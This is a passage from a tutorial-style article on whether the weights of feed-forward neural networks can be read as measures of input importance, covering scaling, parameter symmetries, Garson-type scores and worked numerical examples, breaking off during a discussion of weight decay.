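# Reading the weights of a feed-forward network as measures of importance

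## The parts of a feed-forward network and what importance can mean

A feed-forward neural network is a formula that turns a list of input numbers into a prediction. The inputs pass through one or more layers of simple computing units, always towards the output, and each connection multiplies the value it carries by a number called its weight. A computer finds the weights by adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on examples with known answers. Researchers use such networks to predict crop yields, the properties of solvents or survival after a liver transplant, often because a simple equation would miss curves in the relation between inputs and output.

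A trained network stores what it learned from the examples in its weights and in a few added constants called biases, which makes its conclusions hard to explain. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article, contrasts networks with the expert systems of the time, programs that worked from written rules. A user could ask an expert system which rules had led to a conclusion, but could only look at numbers in a network.

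Many people have taken large weights as a sign that an input matters. According to *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation*, inputs with larger connection weights transfer a stronger signal and so count for more in the model. How far this is right depends on how the formula works and on what it means for an input to matter.

### The formula, symbol by symbol

The simplest network of interest has one layer of units between the inputs and the output. People call it the hidden layer, because its values appear neither in the data nor in the result. With a single output, the whole network is

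y = c + Σ_j v_j · s(b_j + Σ_i w_ij · x_i)

Here x_i is the value of input i, and the input-to-hidden weight w_ij multiplies that value before it enters hidden unit j. The hidden unit adds its weighted inputs and its bias b_j to get its pre-activation a_j. The activation function s converts a_j into the unit's activation. The hidden-to-output weight v_j multiplies that activation before it enters the output, and c is the output's bias. A network with several outputs has a separate weight v_jk from hidden unit j to each output k.

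Most networks whose weights people have tried to read as measures of importance use the logistic function, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or the rectified linear unit (ReLU) as an activation function.

| Activation function | s(a) | Range | Slope at a = 0 | Slope at a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.0066 |
| tanh | (e^a − e^(−a)) / (e^a + e^(−a)) | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.00018 |
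| ReLU | the larger of 0 and a | 0 upwards | 0 just below, 1 just above | 1 |

The logistic function and tanh are S-shaped curves that flatten at both ends. A unit on a flat part of the curve is saturated, which means its pre-activation can change a lot while its activation hardly changes. ReLU is flat only on the negative side, where the unit outputs zero.

The activation function matters when reading weights because it changes how the same weights affect the output. For example, suppose a hidden unit with bias 0.5 and weights 2 and −1 receives the inputs 1 and 3. Its pre-activation is 0.5 + 2 − 3 = −0.5. If the hidden-to-output weight is 4, the unit adds 1.51 to the output under the logistic function, subtracts 1.85 under tanh, and adds nothing under ReLU.

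### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from small random weights. The computer runs an example through the formula, compares the prediction y with the known answer t, and works backwards to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. If the measure of error is E = ½(y − t)², the two kinds of weight have these slopes:

∂E/∂v_j = (y − t) · s(a_j)

∂E/∂w_ij = (y − t) · v_j · s′(a_j) · x_i

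where s′(a_j) is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current pre-activation. The computer shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then does the same again over all the examples, perhaps thousands of times. This is backpropagation.

The procedure is designed only to lower the error. It does not keep a weight in proportion to the importance of its input, so any match between the two is a by-product. Also, when a unit saturates, s′(a_j) in the second formula is close to zero, and so is the correction to every weight that enters the unit. Those weights then barely change, whether or not their size still serves a purpose.

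### From regression coefficients to weights

The habit of reading weights makes most sense as an extension of something that does work. Take the hidden layer away and the formula shrinks to a linear regression:

y = c + Σ_i β_i · x_i

In a linear model, raising x_i by one while holding the other inputs fixed changes y by β_i, whatever the starting point. If the analyst also standardises each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, "one" means one standard deviation for every input, so the coefficients give comparable effects on the prediction. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and the model is fitted by least squares, replacing x_i by its mean raises the mean squared error on the fitted data by exactly β_i². The input with the largest absolute coefficient is then both the one that moves the prediction most and the one whose replacement by its mean would increase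 the error most.

R Documentation's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, the help page of a software function that computes importance scores, calls the weights of a network "partially analogous" to regression coefficients. There is one case in which the analogy is complete. Let each hidden unit pass on its pre-activation unchanged, so that s(a) = a. Multiplying out gives

y = (c + Σ_j v_j · b_j) + Σ_i (Σ_j w_ij · v_j) · x_i

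With linear activation functions, the network is again a regression, and the coefficient of x_i is the sum of the weight products along all routes from that input to the output. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* likewise notes that an input's contribution in this case follows directly from the model's linear coefficients.

A bent activation function spoils this. The slope of the output with respect to x_i is now

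∂y/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j · s′(a_j) · w_ij

Each route still includes both weights, but it is now also multiplied by s′(a_j), which depends on the bias and on the current values of all the inputs. The effect of x_i therefore varies from case to case, and it can change when another input changes. For example, suppose a network with one ReLU unit computes y = 3 · max(0, x − 1), where x follows a standard normal distribution. The weights are always 1 and 3, but in about 84% of cases x is below 1 and a small change in x has no effect on y.

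*Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) objects to weight-based measures in general because the weights leaving a unit do not reflect the unit's importance while the unit is inactive. The objection is strongest against scores that ignore whether units are active. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that one of the earliest such scores, the connection-weight score, ignores all the biases and activation functions.

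A feed-forward network also has more parameters to read than a regression. A regression on three inputs has four, and adding a hidden layer of four units raises the count to 21: twelve input-to-hidden weights, four hidden-to-output weights and five biases. No single parameter is an input's coefficient, so anyone who wants one number per input has to decide how to combine them.

### Three things people mean by "important"

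Even a perfect method for combining the weights would not settle what the resulting number should measure. Someone who calls an input important may mean that changing it changes the output. This is a property of the formula alone, so one can compute it without knowing any correct answers. But one must choose a starting point and how far to move the input, because the slope varies from point to point.

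Importance can also mean that prediction gets worse without the input. Measuring this requires data with known answers, so that error can be calculated. *NeuralSens* (2020) describes the usual procedure, which is to disturb one input at a time and record the change in a chosen error measure. A more thorough procedure is to remove the input and retrain the network from scratch. In a survey of such measures, Bauer and Steppe (1997) grouped changes in the output and changes in the probability of error under one philosophy. It seems better to keep them separate, because they can give very different results.

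Suppose two thermometers hang side by side, so that their standardised readings x1 and x2 are equal in every example, and the right answer depends only on a third standardised input, x3. The formula y = 5·x1 − 5·x2 + x3 then has the same squared error on the examples as y = x3. Whether x1 is important in the longer formula depends on how importance is measured. Moving x1 alone by one standard deviation changes the output by 5, five times the effect of the same change in x3. Holding x1 at its mean while keeping the other weights raises the mean squared error by 25. But retraining without x1 gives predictions that are just as good, and heating the room raises both readings together and leaves the output unchanged.

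In the last sense, an input is important if the thing it measures affects the outcome in the world. This is usually what a scientist or a manager wants to know, and the weights are the least direct evidence of it. A reading of leaf greenness may predict a harvest well, because nitrogen raises both. The network's output may change a lot with the reading, and its predictions may be less accurate without it. But making the leaves greener with paint would not increase the harvest.

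Applied papers differ in how careful they are about what importance means. *Immersive experience scene quality and Environmental Resilience Support*, a tourism study, presents its importance values as rankings of predictors within one model, and says that they measure something different from the path coefficients of its theoretical model. *Preservation of organic carbon in marine sediments* uses a network only to rank processes by importance, not to predict anything. Its ranking is meant to describe the sea floor, so it is only as reliable as the inference from the network to the sediment.

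### From Garson to current practice

Garson published the best-known method in 1991. It divides up the absolute values of the weights to give each input a share, so it does not show the direction of an input's effect. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) credits Goh with modifying the method in 1995. Olden and Jackson introduced an approach in 2002 that adds up products of weights and keeps their signs. In 2004, Olden, Joy and Death tested several methods on simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* and found that Garson's performed worst, although ecologists used it most.

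That finding seems to have deterred few people. Among papers from 2025 or later, *Prediction of speed of sound of deep eutectic solvents* and *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* both rank their inputs with Garson's equation. The solvent paper's reason is that methods based on weights are generally simpler and need less computation than methods that disturb the inputs. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* applies a method under Garson's name to social data, though the core formula it prints contains no hidden-to-output weights.

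In *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols*, the network's inputs are the peak currents of two related chemicals, and its outputs are their concentrations. We would expect each chemical's own current to matter most for its own concentration, and Garson's method ranks it first in both cases. This is mildly reassuring, but a random ranking would get both right one time in four.

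*Type 2 diabetes prediction without labs* multiplies the weights along every path through two hidden layers. It trains 50 networks for each target and reports the median score. The repetition is for stability, which suggests that a score from one trained network was not reliable.

### An example network

The network in Ibrahim (2013), a comparison of seven methods for scoring inputs, is small enough to try these readings by hand. It has three inputs, four hidden units (h1 to h4) and one output, labelled gy. The blogger csiu (2017) copied out its weights in *Day32* and recomputed several of the scores.

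| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 | −0.8604 | 1.0651 | −0.1392 | 1.0666 |
| Weight from x2 | −6.6167 | 1.5142 | −5.3051 | 1.3358 |
| Weight from x3 | −1.7338 | 1.4107 | −1.4207 | 0.7845 |
| Weight to output gy | −5.2075 | 2.0158 | −4.4617 | 1.5858 |

The variables' meanings are uncertain because csiu gives only their labels. Wheat researchers abbreviate grain yield as GY, as in *Evaluation of salinity tolerance in wheat* (Gholizadeh, Mehravi and colleagues, 2025), so gy may well mean grain yield, but that is a guess. There is no comparable clue to what the three inputs mean.

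csiu's post also lists the input-to-hidden weights before training, which all lie between −0.35 and 0.33. During training, the weight from x2 into h1 changed from 0.0562 to −6.6167, while the weight from x1 into h3 changed only from 0.1478 to −0.1392.

The post lists no biases and does not name the activation function, so readers cannot recompute the network's predictions from it. The slope formula still gives two results that hold for any of the three activation functions. First, raising any input can never lower gy. The weights into h1 and h3 and from them to the output are all negative, and the corresponding weights for h2 and h4 are all positive, so each product v_j · w_ij is positive, and s′ is never negative. Second, the output is at least as steep in x2 as in x1 or x3 at every point, because x2 has the largest weight in absolute size into each of the four units, and v_j · s′(a_j) is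 the same for all inputs within a unit. The order of x1 and x3 can depend on which units are away from saturation, because x3 has the larger weight into h1, h2 and h3, but x1 has the larger weight into h4.

It is harder to say how much x2 matters, because the effect of a change in x2 depends on its starting value. Suppose that the activation function is logistic and that the bias of h1, x1 and x3 are all zero. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 then lowers the activation of h1 from 0.5 to 0.0013, which adds 2.60 to the output through the weight of −5.2075. Raising x2 from 1 to 2 adds another 0.007 through the same weight.

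These comparisons are all per unit of each input, on the scale used in the network, and csiu does not record whether Ibrahim standardised the inputs. If x1 ranged over 10 units in the data and x2 over only a tenth of a unit, x1 could easily account for more of the variation in gy, even with the same weights as in the table.

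## Making weights comparable before reading them

The size of a weight depends partly on choices that have no effect on the prediction, such as an input's unit of measurement. Suppose an input is a height in metres, and its weight into a hidden unit is 2. In millimetres every height is a thousand times larger, so the weight that gives the same pre-activation is 0.002. The network makes the same predictions, but anyone who ranks inputs by raw weights will now put height near the bottom.

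### Units of the inputs

The usual correction is to multiply w_ij by the standard deviation of x_i. To see why, let m_i be the mean of x_i, d_i its standard deviation and z_i its standardised value. Putting x_i = m_i + d_i · z_i into the pre-activation gives

a_j = (b_j + Σ_i w_ij · m_i) + Σ_i (w_ij · d_i) · z_i

The same network can be written for standardised inputs by replacing each weight w_ij with a corrected weight w_ij · d_i, where d_i is the standard deviation of x_i, and moving the input means into the bias. Each corrected weight is the change in the pre-activation when x_i rises by one standard deviation.

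The correction can reverse the ranking of two weights. A weight of 0.2 on an input with standard deviation 10 becomes 2, while a weight of 5 on an input with standard deviation 0.1 becomes 0.5. The second weight goes from 25 times the first to a quarter of it.

If the analyst standardised the inputs before training, the weights are already in this form. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7*, points out that changes to the weights and biases can exactly undo any rescaling of the inputs, so standardising is rarely necessary in theory. In practice it makes training faster and less likely to get stuck, so training on standardised inputs will usually give a different network from training on raw inputs and correcting the weights afterwards.

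Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, adds to the effect of the choice of unit. Height needs a weight a thousand times larger in metres than in millimetres to have the same effect, which makes the penalty on that weight a million times larger. A network trained with weight decay may therefore rely less on height if it is in metres. Correcting the weights afterwards shows how much the trained network uses height, but it does not remove the unit's influence on training.

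Measures of spread other than the standard deviation are also reasonable. Sarle suggests scaling each input to run from −1 to 1, which amounts to multiplying its weight by half the input's range. This can change the ranking. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and has weight 2, while x2 has standard deviation 1, a few extreme values at −4 and 4, and weight 1. Then x1 ranks first if the weights are multiplied by standard deviations (1.15 to 1), but x2 ranks first if they are multiplied by half-ranges (4 to 2).

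In *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction*, Samal, Loers and colleagues (2022) warn that importance scores based on first-layer weights can mislead when inputs are on different scales. Some of the networks they review take both gene activity, which varies continuously, and the presence or absence of mutations. The right scale is less clear for a yes-or-no input than for a continuous one.

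### Binary inputs and categories

If an input is 1 for a share p of the cases and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a mutation that half the patients carry, and about 0.1 for one that 1% carry. If both mutations have a weight of 3, multiplying by the standard deviation gives corrected weights of 1.5 and about 0.3.

The raw weight gives the difference in pre-activation between a patient with the mutation and an otherwise identical patient without it. The corrected weight measures how much the mutation makes the pre-activation vary across all the patients. A doctor seeing a carrier probably wants the raw weight, and someone studying what drives the predictions in general probably wants the corrected one.

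Coding the two values as −1 and 1 halves the weight, because the step between them is 2. The standard deviation doubles, so the corrected weight stays the same. But the coding can affect the result of training. Sarle trained 100 networks, each with five tanh hidden units, to tell whether the number of ones among five binary inputs was odd. Very few reached a good solution with the values coded as 0 and 1, but many more did with −1 and 1.

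Categories without an order, such as colours, usually enter a network as one-hot inputs, with one input per category, of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. For example, red, green and blue might have weights 2, 1 and 0 into a hidden unit. Subtracting 2 from all three weights and adding 2 to the bias leaves the pre-activation the same, because exactly one of the inputs is always 1. The weights are now 0, −1 and −2, so blue has gone from the smallest absolute weight to the largest.

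Sarle recommends leaving out one category to avoid this redundancy, unless the training uses something like weight decay that needs all the categories to be treated equally. With one category omitted, the weights are differences from that category, so they depend on the analyst's choice. He also describes effects coding, where a case in the omitted category has −1 on all the remaining inputs, and thermometer coding, which some people recommend for ordered categories. In a thermometer code, red would be 1, 1, 1; green 0, 1, 1; and blue 0, 0, 1.

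| Coding | First weight | Second weight | Third weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-hot, shifted by 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Blue omitted | 2 | 1 | none | 0 |
| Red omitted | none | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Effects coding, blue omitted | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |
| Thermometer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three weights belong to the inputs for red, green and blue, or to the three thermometer inputs in order. Every row gives a pre-activation of 2 for red, 1 for green and 0 for blue.

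scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* notes that reading one coefficient alone means holding the other inputs constant. One-hot inputs cannot change one at a time, because going from green to red changes two of them. It is safer to read the differences between the weights, or to give the whole category a single number, such as the standard deviation of its contribution to the pre-activation across the data. If the three colours are equally common, this standard deviation is 0.82 in every row of the table. For a single binary input it is |w| · √(p(1 − p)), which is the size of the corrected weight above.

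### Changes that leave the output alone

Standardising the inputs does not make the weights unique, because different weights and biases inside the network can still produce the same output for every input. Which changes to them preserve the output depends on the activation function.

**Reordering.** The output is a sum over hidden units, so their order does not affect it. Swapping any two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, as long as each keeps its own incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. This holds for any activation function, provided that all the units in the layer share it. The four hidden units in Ibrahim's network could appear in 24 orders, and the choice of which one to call h1 is arbitrary. Averaging the weight from x1 into h1 over several trained networks is therefore meaningless, because h1 may compute something different in each.

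**Flipping signs.** The tanh function satisfies tanh(−a) = −tanh(a). Reversing the signs of all the weights into a unit, and of its bias, turns its pre-activation from a_j into −a_j. If v_j changes sign as well, the unit contributes

(−v_j) · tanh(−a_j) = v_j · tanh(a_j)

as it did before. The logistic function satisfies s(−a) = 1 − s(a) instead, and the same three reversals give

(−v_j) · s(−a_j) = −v_j + v_j · s(a_j)

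The contribution has fallen by the old v_j, so adding the old v_j to the output bias c restores the output exactly.

If the hidden units in Ibrahim's network are tanh or logistic, flipping h1 and h3 makes every listed weight positive without changing what the network computes. So a minus sign on a single weight doesn't show that anything in the network is "inhibitory".

**Rescaling.** A ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the network's output, although it allows no such flip on its own. For any positive number k, the larger of 0 and k·a is k times the larger of 0 and a. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by k therefore multiplies its activation by k, and dividing its outgoing weight v_j by k cancels this.

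Suppose a ReLU unit has input weights 3 and 1, bias −2 and output weight v = 0.5. For the inputs 2 and 1, its pre-activation is 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, so it adds 2.5 to the output. With input weights 30 and 10, bias −20 and v = 0.05, the pre-activation is 50 and the unit again adds 2.5. For the inputs 0 and 1, the pre-activations are −1 and −10, so the unit adds nothing in either case.

| Activation function | Reorder units | Flip the signs of w, b and v | Multiply w and b by k, divide v by k |
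|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | Yes, if c becomes c + v | No |
| tanh | Yes | Yes | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Not for a single unit | Yes, for any positive k |

*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) explains the logistic entry in the last column by noting that s(k·a) = k·s(a) holds for every a only if k is 1. The same is true of GELU and SiLU, two smoother relatives of ReLU. For a layer of d ReLU units, *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d free scaling factors and d! orderings of the units.

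Networks with several hidden layers allow more freedom in rescaling. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) states the general rule, in which each hidden unit has its own positive factor. A weight between two hidden units is multiplied by the factor of the unit it enters and divided by the factor of the unit it leaves. These factors can give any single nonzero weight between hidden layers any positive size, but they can't change its sign.

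Batch normalisation and softmax also allow weights to change without affecting the network's output, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes. Batch normalisation standardises each unit's weighted sum over a batch of examples. This cancels any positive factor on the unit's incoming weights, so their overall size has no effect on the output, even in a tanh network. Softmax turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, which stay the same if the same number is added to v_jk for every output k. Weights of 2 and 5 from a hidden unit to two classes are therefore equivalent to −3 and 0.

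### What the changes rule out

On a forum for the SAS statistics software, a user named rboire proposed scoring each input by the sum of its absolute weights into the hidden layer, divided by the total for all inputs. Wendy Czika, a SAS employee, replied that completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

Rescaling a hidden unit can change which input ranks first when importance is scored by summing weights. Suppose one ReLU unit has weights 3 and 1 from x1 and x2, and another has weights 1 and 2. The weights sum to 4 for x1 and 3 for x2. If we multiply the second unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the sums become 13 and 21. Now x2 ranks first, although the network still gives the same output for every input.

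In general, a quantity that changes when the weights are altered without changing the network's function describes how the network is written down, not what it computes. This is a serious defect in a measure of importance, though a quantity without it is not necessarily a good measure. The path product w_ij · v_j stays the same under sign flips and rescaling because the changes to the two weights cancel, which is one reason to combine the layers.

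With tanh or logistic units, flips and reordering don't change the total of absolute weights, so Czika's objection is weaker there, but it still applies because a network can have more hidden units than it needs. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) describe how one unit can be split into several copies with the same incoming weights and bias, as long as the copies' outgoing weights add up to the original one. Splitting the second unit above into three copies gives totals of 6 and 7, which reverses the ranking for any activation function. Theiss and colleagues also describe copies whose outgoing weights add up to zero, such as two identical units with outgoing weights of 100 and −100, which look important but contribute nothing to the output.

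Zhao and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only by reordering and sign flips. The conditions must exclude redundant units, such as copies of other units. When they hold, the function determines the absolute value of every weight.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because two trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function, and networks that compute similar functions can have very different weights. For example, tanh is almost a straight line near zero. If x stays between −1 and 1, tanh(0.1x) and 10 · tanh(0.01x) never differ by more than about 0.0003, which is too little to detect in any realistic data set, yet the incoming weight in the first is ten times that in the second.

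ReLU networks can have function-preserving changes beyond reordering and rescaling. For example, these two formulas are equal for every x:

y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

y = 1 + max(0, −x) − max(0, 1 − x)

Both are 0 up to x = 0, rise to 1 at x = 1 and stay there. The outgoing weights are 1 and −1 in both, but the incoming weights have changed from 1 and 1 to −1 and −1. This is possible because max(0, a) = a + max(0, −a), so flipping the sign of a ReLU unit's input leaves a linear remainder. Here the two remainders add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb. Zhao and colleagues summarise an earlier result as ruling out such extra changes in networks with one hidden layer, unless two units switch on at the same boundary. The boundaries here are at 0 and 1, so the summary seems to leave out a condition.

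Depth adds further ways to change weights without changing a network's output. A unit in a second ReLU layer receives only values of zero or more from the first. If its weights are −3 and −1 and its bias is −1, it never switches on, and changing the −3 to −300 makes no difference. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how common this extra freedom is in networks with freshly initialised weights. Their experiments suggest that the chance of a network having no such freedom falls towards 0 as depth increases, and rises towards 1 with more inputs and wider layers. Shallow, wide networks are therefore safer to read, though these estimates do not cover trained networks.

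### Fixing the scale and the sign

The usual fix is to choose one version of the network by convention and read only that version. For ReLU units, one can divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by the norm of the incoming weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), then multiply the outgoing weight v_j by that norm. The unit with incoming weights 3 and 1 has norm √10, or 3.16. If its outgoing weight is 0.5, the rescaled incoming weights are 0.95 and 0.32, and the outgoing weight is 1.58. The version with incoming weights 30 and 10 and outgoing weight 0.05 gives the same result.

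After this step, the incoming weights show only the proportions in which a unit mixes its inputs, and v_j gives the size. The norm adds up weights from different inputs, so it depends on the inputs' units of measurement, and one has to standardise the inputs beforehand.

The convention leaves open whether the norm should include the bias, as it does in Theiss and colleagues' version. Suppose unit A has incoming weights 3 and 1, bias 0 and outgoing weight v = 0.5, while unit B has incoming weights 1 and 1, bias 3 and v = 1. If the norm covers only the incoming weights, the rescaled outgoing weights are 1.58 for A and 1.41 for B, so A looks stronger. If it also includes the bias, A stays at 1.58 but B rises to 3.32, so B looks stronger. The function the units compute gives no reason to prefer either choice.

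Another convention is to use the version with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. For a single ReLU unit with one output, the norm of the incoming weights and bias in this version equals the absolute value of v_j. The example unit, with bias 0, then has weights 1.19 and 0.40 and v = 1.26. This choice is less arbitrary if the network was trained with weight decay on all these parameters. If training reaches a minimum of error plus penalty, the weights must be balanced in this way, because otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the error.

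For tanh and logistic units, only the sign needs fixing. Theiss and colleagues make the first nonzero incoming weight positive, which is simple but can be unstable. Suppose two training runs produce nearly the same unit, with incoming weights 0.01 and −5 in one run and −0.01 and −5 in the other. The convention leaves the first pair unchanged but turns the second into 0.01 and 5, so the large weights end up with opposite signs. In a network with one output, it seems better to make every v_j positive. The sign can then be unstable only when v_j is close to zero, and such a unit usually contributes little. With several outputs, one would have to choose which output to use for setting the sign.

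Sorting the units, for example by the size of v_j, removes the freedom to reorder them. But two units of nearly equal size may still swap places between training runs.

### A sign convention in a model of hearing

Singer, Teramoto and colleagues (2018), in *Sensory cortex is optimized for prediction of future input*, were explicit about their choice of sign convention. They trained a network with 1,600 logistic hidden units to predict the next 15 milliseconds of natural sounds from the previous 200. Training included a penalty on absolute weights, and 167 of the units remained active afterward. They treated each active unit's input-to-hidden weights as its receptive field, the pattern of sound that excites or inhibits it, and compared these fields with recordings from 114 neurons in ferret auditory cortex.

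The sign of a unit's receptive field in the network is arbitrary. In the recorded neurons, excitation comes before inhibition, so Singer and colleagues multiplied the network's receptive fields by −1 where needed to match this order. They did this in all the auditory analyses and treated a rival model the same way.

The convention guarantees the order of excitation and inhibition in the network's units, so that order is no evidence that the network resembles the brain. The timing is better evidence, because many units have a brief first phase followed by a longer phase of the opposite sign, as the neurons do, and flipping signs could not produce that pattern.

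Their formula for the flip contains an error, probably a slip. They correctly reverse the signs of the incoming weights, the hidden bias and the outgoing weight, but they give the new output bias as −c + v, where c is the old output bias and v is the old outgoing weight. The derivation above gives c + v. Suppose c = 1, v = 4 and the pre-activation is 0. The original output is then 1 + 4 · 0.5 = 3. With the derived bias of 5, the flipped network also gives 5 − 4 · 0.5 = 3, but with the printed bias of 3 it gives 1. In general, the printed formula shifts the prediction by −2c, so it is right only when c is zero.

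With the corrected bias, a flip changes neither the prediction nor the training objective, as they claim, because the penalty covers only the absolute values of the weights, not the biases. The receptive fields come from the input-to-hidden weights alone, so the error in the printed formula does not affect the comparison with the ferrets.

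## Ranking inputs by the size of their input-to-hidden weights

The simplest way to rank inputs looks only at the first layer. For each input, one adds up the absolute values of its weights into the hidden units, then compares the totals:

A_i = Σ_j |w_ij|

rboire's proposal on the SAS forum was this sum as a share of the total for all inputs. A newsletter of the Society of Actuaries (2018) similarly suggests judging an input by the weights that leave it, as one would judge a variable in a linear model by its coefficient. One can also add the squares of the weights instead. On Ibrahim's network, the two sums give the same order but different shares:

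| Input | Sum of absolute weights | Share | Sum of squared weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3.13 | 13% | 3.03 | 3% |
| x2 | 14.77 | 64% | 76.00 | 88% |
| x3 | 5.35 | 23% | 7.63 | 9% |

Without the absolute values, positive and negative weights would cancel. The signed weights add up to 1.13 for x1, −9.07 for x2 and −0.96 for x3, which would put x1 ahead of x3. These totals also depend on the arbitrary signs of tanh or logistic units. Flipping the signs of h1 and h3 would change the totals to 3.13, 14.77 and 5.35.

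The sum of squares counts a single large weight more heavily than the absolute sum does. Weights of 3, 0, 0 and 0 have a smaller absolute sum than four weights of 1 (3 versus 4), but a larger sum of squares (9 versus 4). Suppose the hidden units are linear, so that the coefficient of x_i is Σ_j v_j · w_ij, and the output weights v_j are unknown. The absolute sum A_i then describes the largest effect the input could have, because the coefficient can be at most A_i in size if no v_j is larger than 1 in absolute value. The sum of squares describes a typical effect, because the expected square of the coefficient is Σ_j w_ij² if the v_j are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

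A third option is to rank each input by its largest absolute weight alone. *Feature Selection Based on Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints* (2020) compares this with the sum, using a layer added to the network to select inputs. The largest weight seemed to separate relevant from irrelevant inputs more clearly, while the sum showed finer differences between individual inputs.

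### When hidden units do not count equally

All these scores treat the hidden units as equally important to the output. Here is a network of two tanh units, with zero biases, where that goes wrong:

| | h1 | h2 | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight from x1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Weight from x2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight to the output | 0.01 | 2 | |

The score of x1 is more than three times that of x2, but h1 can never add or subtract more than 0.01. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 increases the output by 0.40 when x2 is 0, while the same change in x2 increases it by 1.53 when x1 is 0.

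Training can leave a unit in the same state as h1, because the correction to w_ij is proportional to the unit's output weight, v_j. Once v_j is close to zero, the weights into the unit hardly change, however large they are.

rboire's reason for ignoring the later layers was that every input connects to every hidden unit, so that only the first-layer weights distinguish one input from another. This would be right if the inputs had weights in the same proportions, for example 3, 6 and 9 for one input and 1, 2 and 3 for another. The output would then always be three times as steep in the first input, whatever the later layers did. But nothing in training produces such proportions. *Empirical learning aided by weak domain knowledge* (2010) starts from the intuition that an input's importance is proportional to its average absolute weight, and uses it in reverse, to build prior opinions about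 importance into a network's starting weights and training. Even so, it warns that weights are not necessarily a proper measure of importance, and that the relationship gets more complex as layers are added.

The sum has nevertheless done well in some tests. Atashgahi, Sokar and colleagues (2020), in *Quick and Robust Feature Selection*, applied it to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs. The autoencoder had 1,000 hidden units and was sparse, meaning that most of the possible connections were missing. After each pass through the training data, they removed the 20% of connections with weights closest to zero and added the same number at random.

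One of their data sets, Madelon, has 500 inputs, of which 480 are noise. They deleted inputs one at a time, starting with the lowest score, and trained a separate classifier on the remaining inputs after each deletion. Accuracy peaked after 480 deletions. When they started with the highest scores instead, accuracy fell to chance after 20 deletions.

The same sum was much less reliable in a fully connected autoencoder of the same size. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier given only the 50 top-scoring pixels was right 93.5% of the time with scores from the sparse network and 68.8% of the time with scores from the dense one, where the standard deviation was 28.7 points over five runs. The dense network also did badly on the Madelon dataset, and Atashgahi and colleagues attribute this to dense connections learning the noise as well as the signal. The sparse network's good results may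 therefore be due as much to the pruning during training as to the score.

An autoencoder is also trained without labels, so its weights can at best show which inputs help to reproduce the data. The Madelon dataset probably suits an autoencoder because its 20 useful inputs are five variables and 15 combinations of them. Each useful input helps to reproduce the others, while a noise input helps to reproduce only itself.

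In networks trained on labelled data, the evidence is mixed. In *Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection*, Atashgahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the sum with the average absolute slope of the outputs with respect to each input. On each of 18 data sets, they chose the top 100 inputs by each score and trained a separate classifier on them. In the sparse networks they examined most closely, the slopes led to higher accuracy on 12 data sets, by at most 2.2 percentage points. The sum led to higher accuracy on the other six, by up to 8.8 points, and its average accuracy across all 18 was 0.8 points higher.

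Atashgahi and colleagues conclude that the slopes generally work better, but the two methods look closer to equal in these figures. The three widest gaps all favour the weights, but they come from data sets with fewer than 200 examples, where the results varied a lot between runs.

### Weights left over from the start of training

An input can also have sizeable weights that have nothing to do with what the network learned. If x_i is unrelated to the right answer and to the other inputs, the positive and negative corrections to its weights roughly cancel over the examples, so the weights stay near their random starting values.

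In Ibrahim's network, the absolute starting weights add up to 0.57 for x1, 0.81 for x2 and 0.72 for x3. Ranking the inputs by these sums gives the same order as ranking them after training, which would happen by chance one time in six. Training made the sums so much larger that the starting values make little difference here.

Leftover starting weights matter more in a network with many hidden units. Suppose there are 100 units and the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If a useless input's weights never change, their absolute values sum to about 8. If training changes five of a useful input's weights to 1 and leaves the other 95 alone, their absolute values sum to about 12.6, only 1.6 times as much. The useful input's sum of squares is about six times as large as the useless input's (5.95 to 1), so squaring makes leftover weights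 much less of a problem.

Weight decay shrinks leftover weights. At each step, it subtracts the weight times the learning rate η and the decay strength λ. If nothing else moves the weight consistently, its value after n steps is

w(n) = w(0) · (1 − ηλ)^n

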